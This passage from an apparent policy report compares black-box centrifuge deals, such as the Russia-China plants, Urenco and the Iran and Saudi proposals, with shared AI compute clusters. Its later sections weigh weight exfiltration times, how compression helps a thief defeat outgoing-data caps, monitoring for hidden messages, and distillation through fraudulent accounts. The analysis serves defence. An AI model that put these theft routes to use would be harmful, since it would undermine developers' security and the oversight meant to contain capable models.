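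CNNC probably also learned which type of machine to pursue from seeing the Russian plants work. A developer normally has to spend years finding out which designs will last in industrial service, and China's own pilot had been disappointing. This is an inference from the order of events. Neither Zhang nor Bukharin cites a Chinese engineer who describes learning this way, and Zhang's word "localization" could mean anything from making spare parts to copying a whole centrifuge.

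The dates fit several explanations for China's progress. China took 33 years from the serious start of its programme in 1977 to the Lanzhou demonstration plant, far longer than the 15 to 20 years that Glaser found for national programmes. Counted from the Russian agreement of 1992, it took 18 years, which is within Glaser's range. Russian help could have rescued a stalled programme, but so could a leaked design, lessons from operation or the larger budgets that came with China's nuclear expansion after 2004.

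Research and operating experience could together explain most of China's success. A close resemblance between the Chinese and Russian machines would be easier to explain if someone had also examined the Russian hardware or obtained documents. Nobody outside China and Russia has published a comparison showing how similar the two designs are.

### How Khan got the Urenco designs

Khan was a metallurgist at a Dutch engineering firm that subcontracted for the Urenco programme. In 1974 the firm's client gave him German design documents to help translate into Dutch. He took what he learned to Pakistan.

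None of the protections in a black-box contract would have stopped A.Q. Khan. He didn't need to open a centrifuge casing, because he could see the design in the drawings. He worked for a firm in the supply chain, where people have to handle design information to do their work. The firm had no share in an enrichment plant and bought no enrichment.

The Treaty of Cardiff's rules on nationality, security clearance and need to know would make such access harder today. But the nationality rule doesn't exclude a citizen of one of the four countries who wants to sell secrets, and a translator will always meet the need-to-know rule for the documents they translate.

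Khan's designs may have reached China too. He claimed to have "put up a centrifuge plant" near Hanzhong before 1985, but Arms Control Wonk treats the claim with caution, and Zhang considers it unclear whether Khan contributed much to the pilot plant there. If the story is true, China had stolen Urenco technology for years and still had to buy centrifuges from Russia. Glaser's view that the decisive knowledge lies in manufacturing would explain this. But Pakistan did build working centrifuges from what Khan brought home, so stolen drawings can be very useful to a state willing to spend years learning to use them.

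### Where leaks start

Russia had trouble with insiders as well. Bukharin reports that in 2000 its security service, the FSB, arrested a Chinese national who was buying centrifuge documents and equipment from enrichment workers in the Urals. He does not say whether the buyer was acting for a government or a company, or whether anything had left the country. China was then two years from its first centrifuge. The arrest is slight evidence that the supplied plants had not revealed all the know-how, because a buyer who had everything he needed from Hanzhong would have had little reason to take such a risk in Russia.

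| Where a leak can start | Known or alleged case | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Technology holder's own staff | Attempted purchase from workers in the Urals, 2000 | Security clearance, need to know, criminal law |
| Subcontractors and suppliers | Khan in the Netherlands, 1974 | The same rules, applied by a firm the holder does not run |
| The customer's operators | Alleged attempt to copy Russian centrifuges in China | Closed machines, a ban on copying, visits by the supplier |
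| Maintenance and technical support | None published for a supplied plant | Machines that need no maintenance, supervised visits |
| Failed and discarded machines | None published | Disposal under the supplier's supervision |

The two best-documented cases, Khan and the Urals arrest, both involve people on the technology holder's side. A black box can increase the risk of leaks from that side in one respect. Because the customer is not allowed to make or assemble the machines, the holder has to keep factories, subcontractors and travelling specialists for as long as it has customers, and each of them needs some of the know-how. The customer's staff may outnumber the holder's specialists at the plant, but they normally know much less that they could leak.

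Maintenance is the easiest channel to close, at least for a centrifuge that runs until it fails and is never repaired. But the failed machine still contains every part. The first three Russian phases in China needed some 400,000 centrifuges, at about 2.5 SWU a year each. If one in a thousand failed each year, the operator would have 400 broken machines to store or destroy, and losing track of one would be enough to give an engineer something to study.

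Russia dealt with this problem late. The 2007 protocol obliges China to dispose of broken centrifuges and lets Russia monitor the process. Aladko presents this as an addition to the earlier terms. By then the first plant had been running for ten years, and CNNC had made its own centrifuge five years earlier. Previous contracts between the companies may have covered broken centrifuges, but those contracts are not public.

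A technology holder should therefore worry about its own employees and suppliers at least as much as about the customer, and should account for every machine until it is destroyed. Rules for the customer still matter because the customer's staff have the longest access to the hardware, but such rules are easier to write than to enforce. Russia's specialists had the right to visit the Chinese plants, but neither government has published what they found.

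### What three buyers can prove

The three countries with black-box plants, China, France and the United States, had all worked on their own centrifuges before, so it is hard to tell what they learned from the plants. Areva, for example, could observe a good deal at Georges Besse II, but its parent had run a centrifuge programme until 1978. If such a buyer later builds a good machine, it might have done so without the plant, and if it doesn't, it may have preferred to keep buying. A country with no enrichment research that ran a supplied plant for twenty years would be a much better test, but no supplier has created such a case.

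Even China's success is only weak evidence that the design leaked. Suppose a country with China's engineers has a 90 per cent chance of building its own centrifuge with the supplier's design and a 70 per cent chance without it. Someone who thought a leak 50 per cent likely would raise that to only 56 per cent after learning that China had succeeded. These numbers are invented, but the shift stays small as long as China had a good chance of succeeding without a leak.

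Withholding the design did not keep a capable and determined buyer dependent for more than about 13 years, counted from the opening of the first Russian plant to the Lanzhou demonstration plant. By then Russia had opened two more phases, sold a fourth and begun to use newer centrifuges at home, so it may have judged the sale commercially worthwhile. A government trying to stop another country from ever building centrifuges would have to judge such a sale differently.

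The lack of confirmed leaks from France and the United States is not very reassuring either. If one in three black-box arrangements leaked and outsiders discovered half of the leaks, the chance of discovering none in three cases would be 58 per cent (five-sixths cubed). Outsiders may discover fewer than half. The world found out about Khan because Pakistan built a weapons programme with what he took and his network sold it on. A company that used a supplier's design to improve its own centrifuge would keep silent because it had broken its contract, and the supplier might not want to announce the leak for fear of losing other sales.

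## Does a black box stop the host country from misusing the plant?

A closed casing can keep a customer from learning how to build another centrifuge, but it does not control how the customer uses the centrifuges already in the plant. A government could take over a supplied plant and use it for military purposes without knowing the design. To prevent that, the supplier needs an agreement on what the plant may produce, inspectors who can check, and some way of stopping the plant if the host breaks the agreement.

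The centrifuges themselves can't limit how far the host country enriches uranium. In February 2006 Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, Ali Larijani, said the country could use modern centrifuges "which permit only limited enrichment". Jeffrey Lewis asked half a dozen technical specialists what this meant, and wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Centrifuges & Limited Enrichment* (2006) that no such centrifuge exists.

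### What the Treaty of Cardiff says about use

The treaty behind Georges Besse II protects the design in Article VII and deals separately, in Articles IV and V, with what the plant makes and who checks it. In the copy that Smith circulated at the NRC, all four governments undertake in Article IV(1) that the technology will not help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. They add in the side letter that this commitment goes no further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV(2) applies only to France, whose government must ensure that nobody who builds or runs a plant in France with ETC's machines produces weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.

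The side letter also limits such a plant to uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235. This limit is easier to enforce than a ban based on purpose, because an inspector can measure a concentration but has to infer what the uranium is for.

Article IV, titled "Peaceful Use", allows some military work. Georges Besse II supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). That fuel is enriched to below the 20 per cent limit and is not used in weapons.

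The side letter is weaker than the treaty on IAEA inspections. Article V(2) of the treaty requires the French plant to be "placed and remain under safeguards of the IAEA". In the side letter, the governments promise to keep the plant on the list of those eligible for inspection. As at Angarsk, this does not oblige the IAEA to inspect it. The governments promise only their "best endeavours" to have it inspected as Urenco's plants in Europe are. France's duties under the Euratom treaty, which provides for its own inspectors, do not change.

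The treaty provides almost no way to stop the plant. A dispute goes first to the Quadripartite Committee, where France has a vote and decisions must be unanimous. If the committee and then negotiation fail to settle it, a government can request binding arbitration, but any other government, including France, can block that by objecting on security grounds. The Urenco side could try to use its half of ETC's board to hold up new centrifuges, but the installed ones need no maintenance and would keep running, so the host could do without the supplier for a long time. The supplier also cannot shut them off remotely, whereas an AI developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers.

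France is a weak test of these clauses because it already had nuclear weapons and observes a voluntary moratorium on producing material for more of them.

### Britain's request to Urenco

Britain is now a harder case. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help re-establish a fuel cycle "for reactor fuel for defence purposes". British submarine reactors use weapons-grade uranium, which Britain has obtained from the United States since it stopped making its own in 1962.

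The Treaty of Almelo forbids Urenco's joint enterprises from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but the ban does not cover naval fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks the partners would be unlikely to approve military production at Urenco's existing plant at Capenhurst, and that Britain will probably build a separate plant with ETC's machines. Almelo's ban on using the technology outside the partnership applies only to commercial work. Neither of the committees supervising the two treaties has explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member government. The other governments could still block the supply through Urenco's and Orano's votes in ETC, although this would formally be an internal company decision.

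They seem unlikely to do so. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament the same day that Urenco was obliged to cooperate, because when Urenco was founded Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence. Laka, a Dutch foundation critical of nuclear power, accused him of abandoning the separation between civil and military uses, according to *Den Haag hängt mit drin*, a report in the German newspaper junge Welt. Germany had made no public statement when the panel wrote.

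Britain asked openly and appears to be complying with both treaties, so this is not misuse in the sense of breaking a promise. But anyone who thought the treaties limited Urenco's technology to civil use was mistaken. Secrecy is irrelevant here because Britain helped develop the centrifuge.

### Whose soil the plant stands on

The party that physically controls the plant can break a treaty more easily than the others. At Angarsk that party is Russia, which could stop deliveries to the foreign shareholders, while they could not seize the centrifuges. If the same machines stood on a customer's territory, the customer could expel the foreign staff and keep the plant.

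Many governments still want to keep the option of a plant at home. Ruchkin reports that Germany proposed an alternative in 2006, in which the IAEA would run a plant on an extraterritorial site so that no single state would be in charge.

| Where the plant stands | Main danger | What the injured side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Technology holder's soil (Angarsk) | The holder cuts off a partner | Complain, negotiate or buy elsewhere |
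| Customer's soil (the 2006 plan for Iran) | The host seizes the plant | Withhold new machines, impose sanctions or use force |
| Extraterritorial site (the German proposal) | The surrounding state blocks access or takes the site | Appeal to the IAEA and its member governments |

Nobody has built the German version. It would reduce the danger that a supplier cuts off supply for political reasons, but the site would still depend on a neighbouring state for roads and probably for electricity.

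### A shared plant in Iran

The most detailed plan for a black box in a distrusted host country came from Geoffrey Forden, who had worked for the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, and Sir John Thomson, a retired British diplomat and founding chairman of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (Thomson and Forden, 2006) took up an option that an IAEA expert group had examined the year before. Under their plan, Iran and Western governments would jointly own and run an enrichment plant in Iran, and Iran would promise not to enrich anywhere else.

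The two men gave the terms in *Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*, an opinion article in The Forward. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment to a partnership with Britain, France and Germany. The partnership would also lease about 50,000 Urenco centrifuges and install them in batches over seven years or more. Lewis (2006), in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*, gives the planned capacity as 5 million SWU a year, or about 100 SWU per machine. The two men expected Iran to have up to 20 reactors by 2035. At the earlier figure of 137,000 SWU per reactor, these would use about 2.7 million SWU a year, leaving nearly half of the output for other customers.

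Each side would keep its centrifuge technology secret from the other. Only nationals of the Urenco countries would handle the sensitive parts of Urenco's centrifuges. The plant would run Iran's older centrifuges until Urenco's were ready, and only Iranians would handle the sensitive parts of the Iranian machines.

Separate terms would control how the plant was used. Foreigners would be the majority on every shift and hold the key management posts. The IAEA would inspect under its standard agreement and under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and Iran would accept further measures written for this plant. Forden and Thomson argued that foreigners working with Iran's specialists day and night would understand what those specialists were doing, which would make a secret second programme harder to run.

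### What if the host seized it?

Lewis thought the plan better than the alternative then under discussion, but saw an obvious problem in that Iran could nationalise the plant and expel the inspectors. A foreign majority on each shift would then be useless. Forden and Thomson accepted that this was possible, but replied that Iran would be seizing the property of powerful governments with many ways to retaliate, and would be announcing that it wanted nuclear weapons before it had any. If Iran's leaders were already determined to build a bomb, they would do better to refuse the plan.

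This answer works well for a government that has made up its mind before it signs, but less well if the government changes its mind or is replaced fifteen years later, when all 50,000 centrifuges would be in place.

Forden and Thomson therefore wanted the centrifuges to disable themselves after a takeover. Centrifuges normally run without a break, so a designer might be able to make a critical part fail if someone stopped the machines to convert the plant. Iran would then need many years of development work before it could use them. Secrecy helps control use here because a host that knew how to make the broken part could replace it. Lewis noted that the most disputed feature of the plan, giving Iran centrifuges about 50 times as powerful as its own, also worked as a safeguard because the better machines would be harder to repair.

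Before he had read this explanation, Lewis called self-destruction "too clever by half" and asked for a real example of a large industrial plant with such a mechanism. The longer article explained how it might work, but the passage he quoted said only that it "might be possible". A part that breaks when the machine stops might also break in a long power failure. Iran would have to trust foreign engineers' assurances that nothing else could trigger the mechanism, and the suppliers would have to trust that Iranian engineers could not bypass it once they had sole control of the plant. Neither side could test it thoroughly without destroying centrifuges.

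Lewis himself suggested a cruder safeguard, in which the builders could remove some of the earth above the underground halls at Natanz so that an air strike could reach them. The United States and Israel have since bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which shows that a threat of force against a host can be real. But disabling a plant does not account for the uranium it has already produced. In November 2026, mediators were still trying to get IAEA inspectors back into the bombed sites, and the United States and Iran were still arguing over 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to Boston 25 News' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say*.

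A takeover would also leave the host with trained staff. David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of ISIS, an American research group, raised this problem in 2006 when they objected to a different proposal, under which Iran would have kept its own small plant under inspection. They warned that experience at a declared plant would make an undeclared one harder to detect. Forden and Thomson conceded that Iranians would gain from sophisticated work alongside Western technicians, but denied that they would quickly master the technology as a result. Thomson added in an open letter that international staff would make covert work more difficult, and that Iran would struggle to copy the black-box machines.

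The Chinese case supports both sides. CNNC's staff learned to run centrifuge plants from the Russian ones, but CNNC took 13 years to start up its own. In a shared Iranian plant, the foreign majority would have slowed this learning, at least while the foreigners stayed.

Iran might never have agreed to the plan. Arms Control Wonk doubted that it would, even though Lewis considered multinational plants a promising idea.

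### The Iran talks since 2025

Iran now makes its own centrifuges, so a foreign supplier has much less know-how to withhold than it did in 2006. The consortium proposals of the past two years are mainly about where enrichment happens and who is present.

Press accounts of the American position changed within weeks. According to Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, the first reports on 13 May 2025 said Iran would continue to enrich uranium up to 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power reactors. Days later, Axios reported that the United States wanted the consortium's plants outside Iran, and the New York Times reported that an American document called for Iran to stop enriching altogether.

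The Washington Institute, an American think tank, listed "black-box operations" as one possible model, in which a country would house a plant. A later article in Responsible Statecraft discussed nearly the reverse, with Iran making the centrifuges and the enrichment taking place in a neutral country or on an Iranian island. If the plant were in a neutral country, Iran would hold the technology, and the host might be the one that had to be kept from learning the design. An island would be easier to watch than a mainland site, but Iran could still seize the plant.

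In February 2026, unnamed Iranian officials described an offer to suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then join a regional consortium, according to a New York Times report cited in i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. American negotiators reportedly demanded that Iran permanently dismantle its three main sites. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

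By late November 2026, neither the United States nor Iran appeared to have published a text for a shared plant. The White House had called enrichment in Iran a "red line" in April. In early November, a senior Iranian official said Iran had sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar, to be discussed only after Washington met seven demands, but gave no details (Reuters, *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026).

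The other news reports, both based on unnamed sources of the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, contradict each other. On 9 November, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed a report that Washington had accepted enrichment to 3.67 per cent in Iran. Twelve days later, the channel reported that the talks were deadlocked and that Washington was demanding written guarantees that Iran would not resume enrichment, according to Profile.ru's *Переговоры США и Ирана зашли в тупик из-за споров об уране* (2026). Neither account mentions foreign operators or a black box.

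### The proposed plant in Saudi Arabia

The American agreement with Saudi Arabia is further along, but its enrichment provisions are less clear than the headlines suggest. The two governments' energy ministers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement and a bilateral safeguards agreement on 22 July 2026. The US Energy Department announced the signing and said the deal would go to Congress, but released few details.

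Most of what is known about a possible Saudi enrichment plant comes from the press. In the AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement that could pave way* (2026), one unnamed person said the agreement allows for a plant in Saudi Arabia after a joint study, and another said it does not include the Additional Protocol. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*, stated more firmly that the deal allows the kingdom to enrich uranium. The United Arab Emirates gave up that option in its own 2009 agreement with the United States.

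Neither report names an operator for the plant, though commentators often imagine that Americans would run it and keep Saudi staff away from the design. The AP wrote only that American firms would help to develop the nuclear programme. If the plant used ETC's machines, the Quadripartite Committee would have to approve the transfer unanimously, whereas Washington could decide alone on a purely American design.

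An American crew could keep the centrifuge design secret and would notice an attempt to change what the plant produced, but it could not stop the Saudi government from sending the crew home. The crown prince has said that his country would build a nuclear weapon if Iran did, so the supplier has to plan for a change of policy. Inspections therefore matter a great deal, and critics think they are the weakest part of the deal. Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies objected that Washington was willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology without the expected oversight. The Cardiff governments had at least promised to seek inspections that included the Additional Protocol for the plant in France, even though France already had nuclear weapons.

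Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied that the United States would not make any agreement that led to a risk of proliferation. Saudi Arabia argued that it could turn to China or Russia, which set different conditions. An American plant might be safer than the one the kingdom would otherwise get, but only if a rival supplier were willing to sell it enrichment technology. Russia has preferred to sell shares in an enrichment centre on its own territory.

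Congress has 90 session days to object, and would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto. The outcome was still undecided in late October, when Brookings published *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026). Even if the agreement takes effect, the study has to come first and construction would take years.

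## What would partners in a shared AI cluster have to be kept from learning?

When governments or companies share AI compute (the capacity of a cluster of AI chips), a partner can get machine time for its own work, answers from a model that someone else controls, or a share in a model that the partners train together. A partner learns almost nothing about anyone else's model from machine time, but it can learn a good deal from answers and the most from joint training.

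Sharing machine time is ordinary cloud rental. A university that gets 1,000 chips for a month loads its own program and data, takes away the results, and never needs anyone else's model weights. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The university's secrets are the ones at risk, because its work runs on somebody else's machines.

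A partner can send questions to a model and receive only its answers, as text, code or images. This resembles Ukraine's position at Angarsk, where it was a shareholder and could order enriched uranium but had no access to the centrifuges. The developer keeps the model's weights, although it may have to put them on a partner's machines if that partner insists on hosting the cluster.

In joint training, a partner contributes chips, data or staff and will expect something in return. If every partner receives a copy of the finished weights, there is no black box. If one partner keeps the weights and the others can only use the model, the others are much like buyers of answers, except that their engineers may have learned how to make such a model.

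### Weights, methods and chips

An AI developer mainly has to hide its model's weights and its methods from its partners. The methods are the training code, data selection and experimental knowledge it used to make the model. The chip designs usually belong to another company, which has its own reasons to protect them.

| Secret | Can someone copy it? | Does use reveal it? | Is having it enough to reproduce the capability? |
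|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge design | Drawings, yes; each machine has to be built | Operators learn how the machine performs, but not how to make it | No, manufacturing skill takes years to develop |
| Weights | Yes, exactly, as a computer file | Answers do not reveal the numbers but can train another model | Yes for running this model, given enough chips; no for making its successor |
| Methods | Yes, partly by word of mouth | Answers give hints; working on the training reveals much more | No, training also takes chips, data and skilled staff |
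| Chip design | Design files, yes; each chip has to be manufactured | Users learn how the chip performs; its owner could take one apart | No, production needs an advanced factory |

Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can run as many copies as their chips allow, whereas someone who steals one centrifuge still faces a long engineering project. RAND, a research organisation, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company in its 2024 report on securing them, because a single set of files contains the result of everything the company spent on data, algorithms and computing. The thief still wouldn't know how the developer made the weights, so could fall behind when the next model came out.

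Chip design is the closest match to centrifuge design, because having a chip doesn't give anyone the ability to manufacture it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research institute Epoch AI, describes China as still behind in making AI chips, although Chinese companies can smuggle foreign ones or rent them through the cloud. Chip makers also sell to many customers already, so a shared cluster would add little to the risk of exposing their designs.

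### How long it takes to copy a model

Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers among its weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is about that size, according to Epoch AI. If each parameter takes up one byte, the whole model is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it out of a data centre depends on the connection:

8 trillion bits ÷ 10 gigabits a second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

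8 trillion bits ÷ 1 megabit a second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

The lower speed would give security staff three months to notice a theft that, at the higher speed, could finish before they had worked out what was happening. This is why people have proposed limiting outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the underlying argument that an attacker cannot steal more than 10 gigabytes from a data centre that has let out only 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use.

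The limit applies even if nobody detects the attack, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends hardware that caps outgoing data at a level based on the model's size. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in RAND's 2024 report, meant to withstand the most capable states. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

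A tight cap also restricts legitimate users. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words and take up roughly four bytes each. One megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, so if each user receives 50 tokens a second, only about 600 people can use the model at once. Raising the cap to 100 megabits a second allows about 60,000 users, but someone could then copy the whole model out in 22 hours. Images and video use up the allowance much faster.

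Engineers can ease this conflict by compressing the text, removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, or putting systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests having the strongest model send only very short replies to a weaker model outside, which then writes the full text. The partner loses something with every method except compression. It might receive an answer without the reasoning needed to check it, or text written largely by the weaker model.

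Compression can also help the thief, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns. If the thief could shrink the terabyte to a quarter of its size and still have a useful model, the 93 days would become 23. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so compression should still favour the defender, but anyone setting a cap needs to allow for the theft of compressed weights.

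A cap only delays a leak, because the connection stays open after the 93 days. The SL5 guidance therefore adds tracking of how much data has left and monitoring for hidden messages. *Verifying LLM Inference* recommends that the server send a message only in reply to a request from outside. These measures don't stop a technician from carrying a storage drive out of the building, which matters when the cluster is on a partner's territory.

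Joint training is particularly hard under such limits. Sites in two countries that split a training run usually have to repeatedly exchange updates about as large as the model. At one megabit a second, a single exchange could take three months. The partners would have to train at one site or treat both as a single protected area, with a fast connection between them and people at each end who could copy the model.

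RAND's 2024 report was an early attempt to set security levels for weights, and more specific designs have followed. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026), the American standards agency, lists talks on a RAND standard for Security Level 3, requirements for Level 5, and a data-centre framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. The same month, NIST circulated a draft on threats and gaps in protection, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for data centres that only run trained models. The design separates the systems inside from each other and uses data diodes, which physically limit data to flowing in one direction.

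### Answers can train another model

A limit on outgoing data protects a model's weights much better than its abilities. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens of answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, are enough to pass on much of its ability to another model. At four bytes a token, that is 16 gigabytes of text. A one-megabit-per-second connection that would take 93 days to send the weights could send this text in about a day and a half.

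AI differs most sharply from enrichment in what customers can learn from the output. Enriched uranium reveals nothing about the centrifuge that made it, but an AI customer can save every answer it receives and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and developers also use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

Distilling a competitor's model without permission usually breaks its terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). That month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a US House committee (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*).

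The numbers had grown a lot by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave figures for five companies. The last column shows each total divided by the number of days in the period, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
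| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. The companies did not use all of them to train models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, returned its answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic, which competes with all of these companies, counted the exchanges and decided which company was behind each account.

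The US government supports the accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from September, names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. But some of its dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. R1 had come out early that year. DeepSeek could have used the two models for later versions of V3, but not in the period the advisory gives.

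China has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back China's AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the campaign against distillation to American worry about China's progress, especially its open models. That may be part of the motive, but it would not show that the exchanges didn't happen.

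### How much ability do the answers pass on?

The size of the campaigns does not show how much they helped. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, although the company could not measure them precisely. Anthropic has since reported that distillation brought significant gains in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* goes further, concluding from Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026 that distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models.

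The clearest public numbers come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI considered these and other cases weak evidence, but concluded from them that distillation might let a developer reach a given level of performance with several times less compute. It doubted that this could make up for having only a tenth of a competitor's compute, and warned that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

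Two people who train models think the effect is smaller. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this was enough to improve a model noticeably but not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' success. He dismissed DeepSeek's share, then 150,000 exchanges, as too small to matter. By July DeepSeek was making more than that in a few hours, so this part of his assessment is out of date.

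His main argument does not depend on the volume. Developers now get much of a model's reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The attempts have to come from the model in training, so another model's answers can't replace them, and generating them takes most of the computing. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by someone at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same case and points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to start from. The result was less efficient and a little odd, but it worked. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write examples, as American ones do, though this is slower and more expensive.

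Starting from a stronger model's answers still seems to help. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) compared a distilled model with one trained by reinforcement learning alone and found that the distilled one reasoned more flexibly, more often trying several approaches to a problem and commenting on its own thinking. This is evidence that answers can pass on ways of reasoning as well as facts.

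Both sides agree that a model's answers give a developer a head start, but that the developer must then do a great deal of training on its own chips. A partner that received only answers might lack the chips to make use of them, and one that received only machine time would have no teacher model to learn from. A partner that received large amounts of both could train a rival model on the shared cluster, so an agreement that offers both would need rules about what the partner may do with its machine time.

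The usual defences against distillation are designed for strangers. Anthropic looks for networks of fake accounts, asks users it suspects to prove their identity, and has its models summarise their reasoning before users see it. But a partner uses its own name and may have good reasons to ask millions of questions. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A government that paid for a share of the cluster would be unlikely to accept this, since its hospitals and ministries might rely on the altered answers.

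The developer could ban distillation by contract and check the partner's questions for signs of it, but the partner may not want a foreign company reading them. The developer could also hold back its strongest model. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Holding back the best model is effective, but it leaves the partner with a share in a weaker model than the developer uses.

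Even a partner that never trains a model could become a source of training data for someone who does. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Those people may not have known. A partner would therefore have to keep the answers it received secure. Anthropic also says that a distilled model does not inherit the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to do harm.

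### Methods travel with people

Methods are harder to confine than weights because they exist in many places. A RAND study on protecting what it calls algorithmic insights lists code, documents, messages and people's memories among them. Someone can give away an important insight in conversation or leave it visible on a screen, and a single sentence is too small for a cap on outgoing data to block. RAND estimates that such improvements roughly triple effective compute each year. A partner that learned a year's worth of them could do about as much with 10,000 chips as it could previously have done with 30,000.

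Many methods spread without theft. According to Epoch AI, researchers talk to each other, move between companies and reconstruct results from what developers have published. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, in some cases with several times less computing. Knowing that an approach works helps even without the details, as it probably did for CNNC at Hanzhong.

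The gap between closed models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long an AI developer can stay ahead. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January (listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

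Other estimates are longer. DeepSeek put its V4 model 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, which CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, as on public ones. On that basis, Epoch AI's estimate of four months could be closer to eight. The real lead may be longer still when a developer uses a model internally before releasing it.

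An open model four months behind may owe its position to copied ideas, distillation, its developer's own research or more chips. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, so these figures don't show the effect of methods alone. They still suggest that keeping weights and methods secret delays a capable competitor by months, whereas CNNC took 13 years. A partner without experienced researchers or much computing power would take longer than DeepSeek.

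Joint training leaves the developer little room to hide its methods from a partner's engineers. ETC can hide a centrifuge's design from the people who run the machine, but an engineer who adjusts a training run has to know the developer's methods, including what data went in, what the developers have already tried and why the last attempt failed. A strict need-to-know rule like the one in the Treaty of Cardiff would either keep the engineer from doing the job or allow access to most of the information it was meant to protect. The partner could contribute chips and money and leave the training to the developer's staff, but it would then learn as little about making models as Eurodif's foreign owners learned about enrichment.

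## Can a model run on machines whose owner cannot read its weights?

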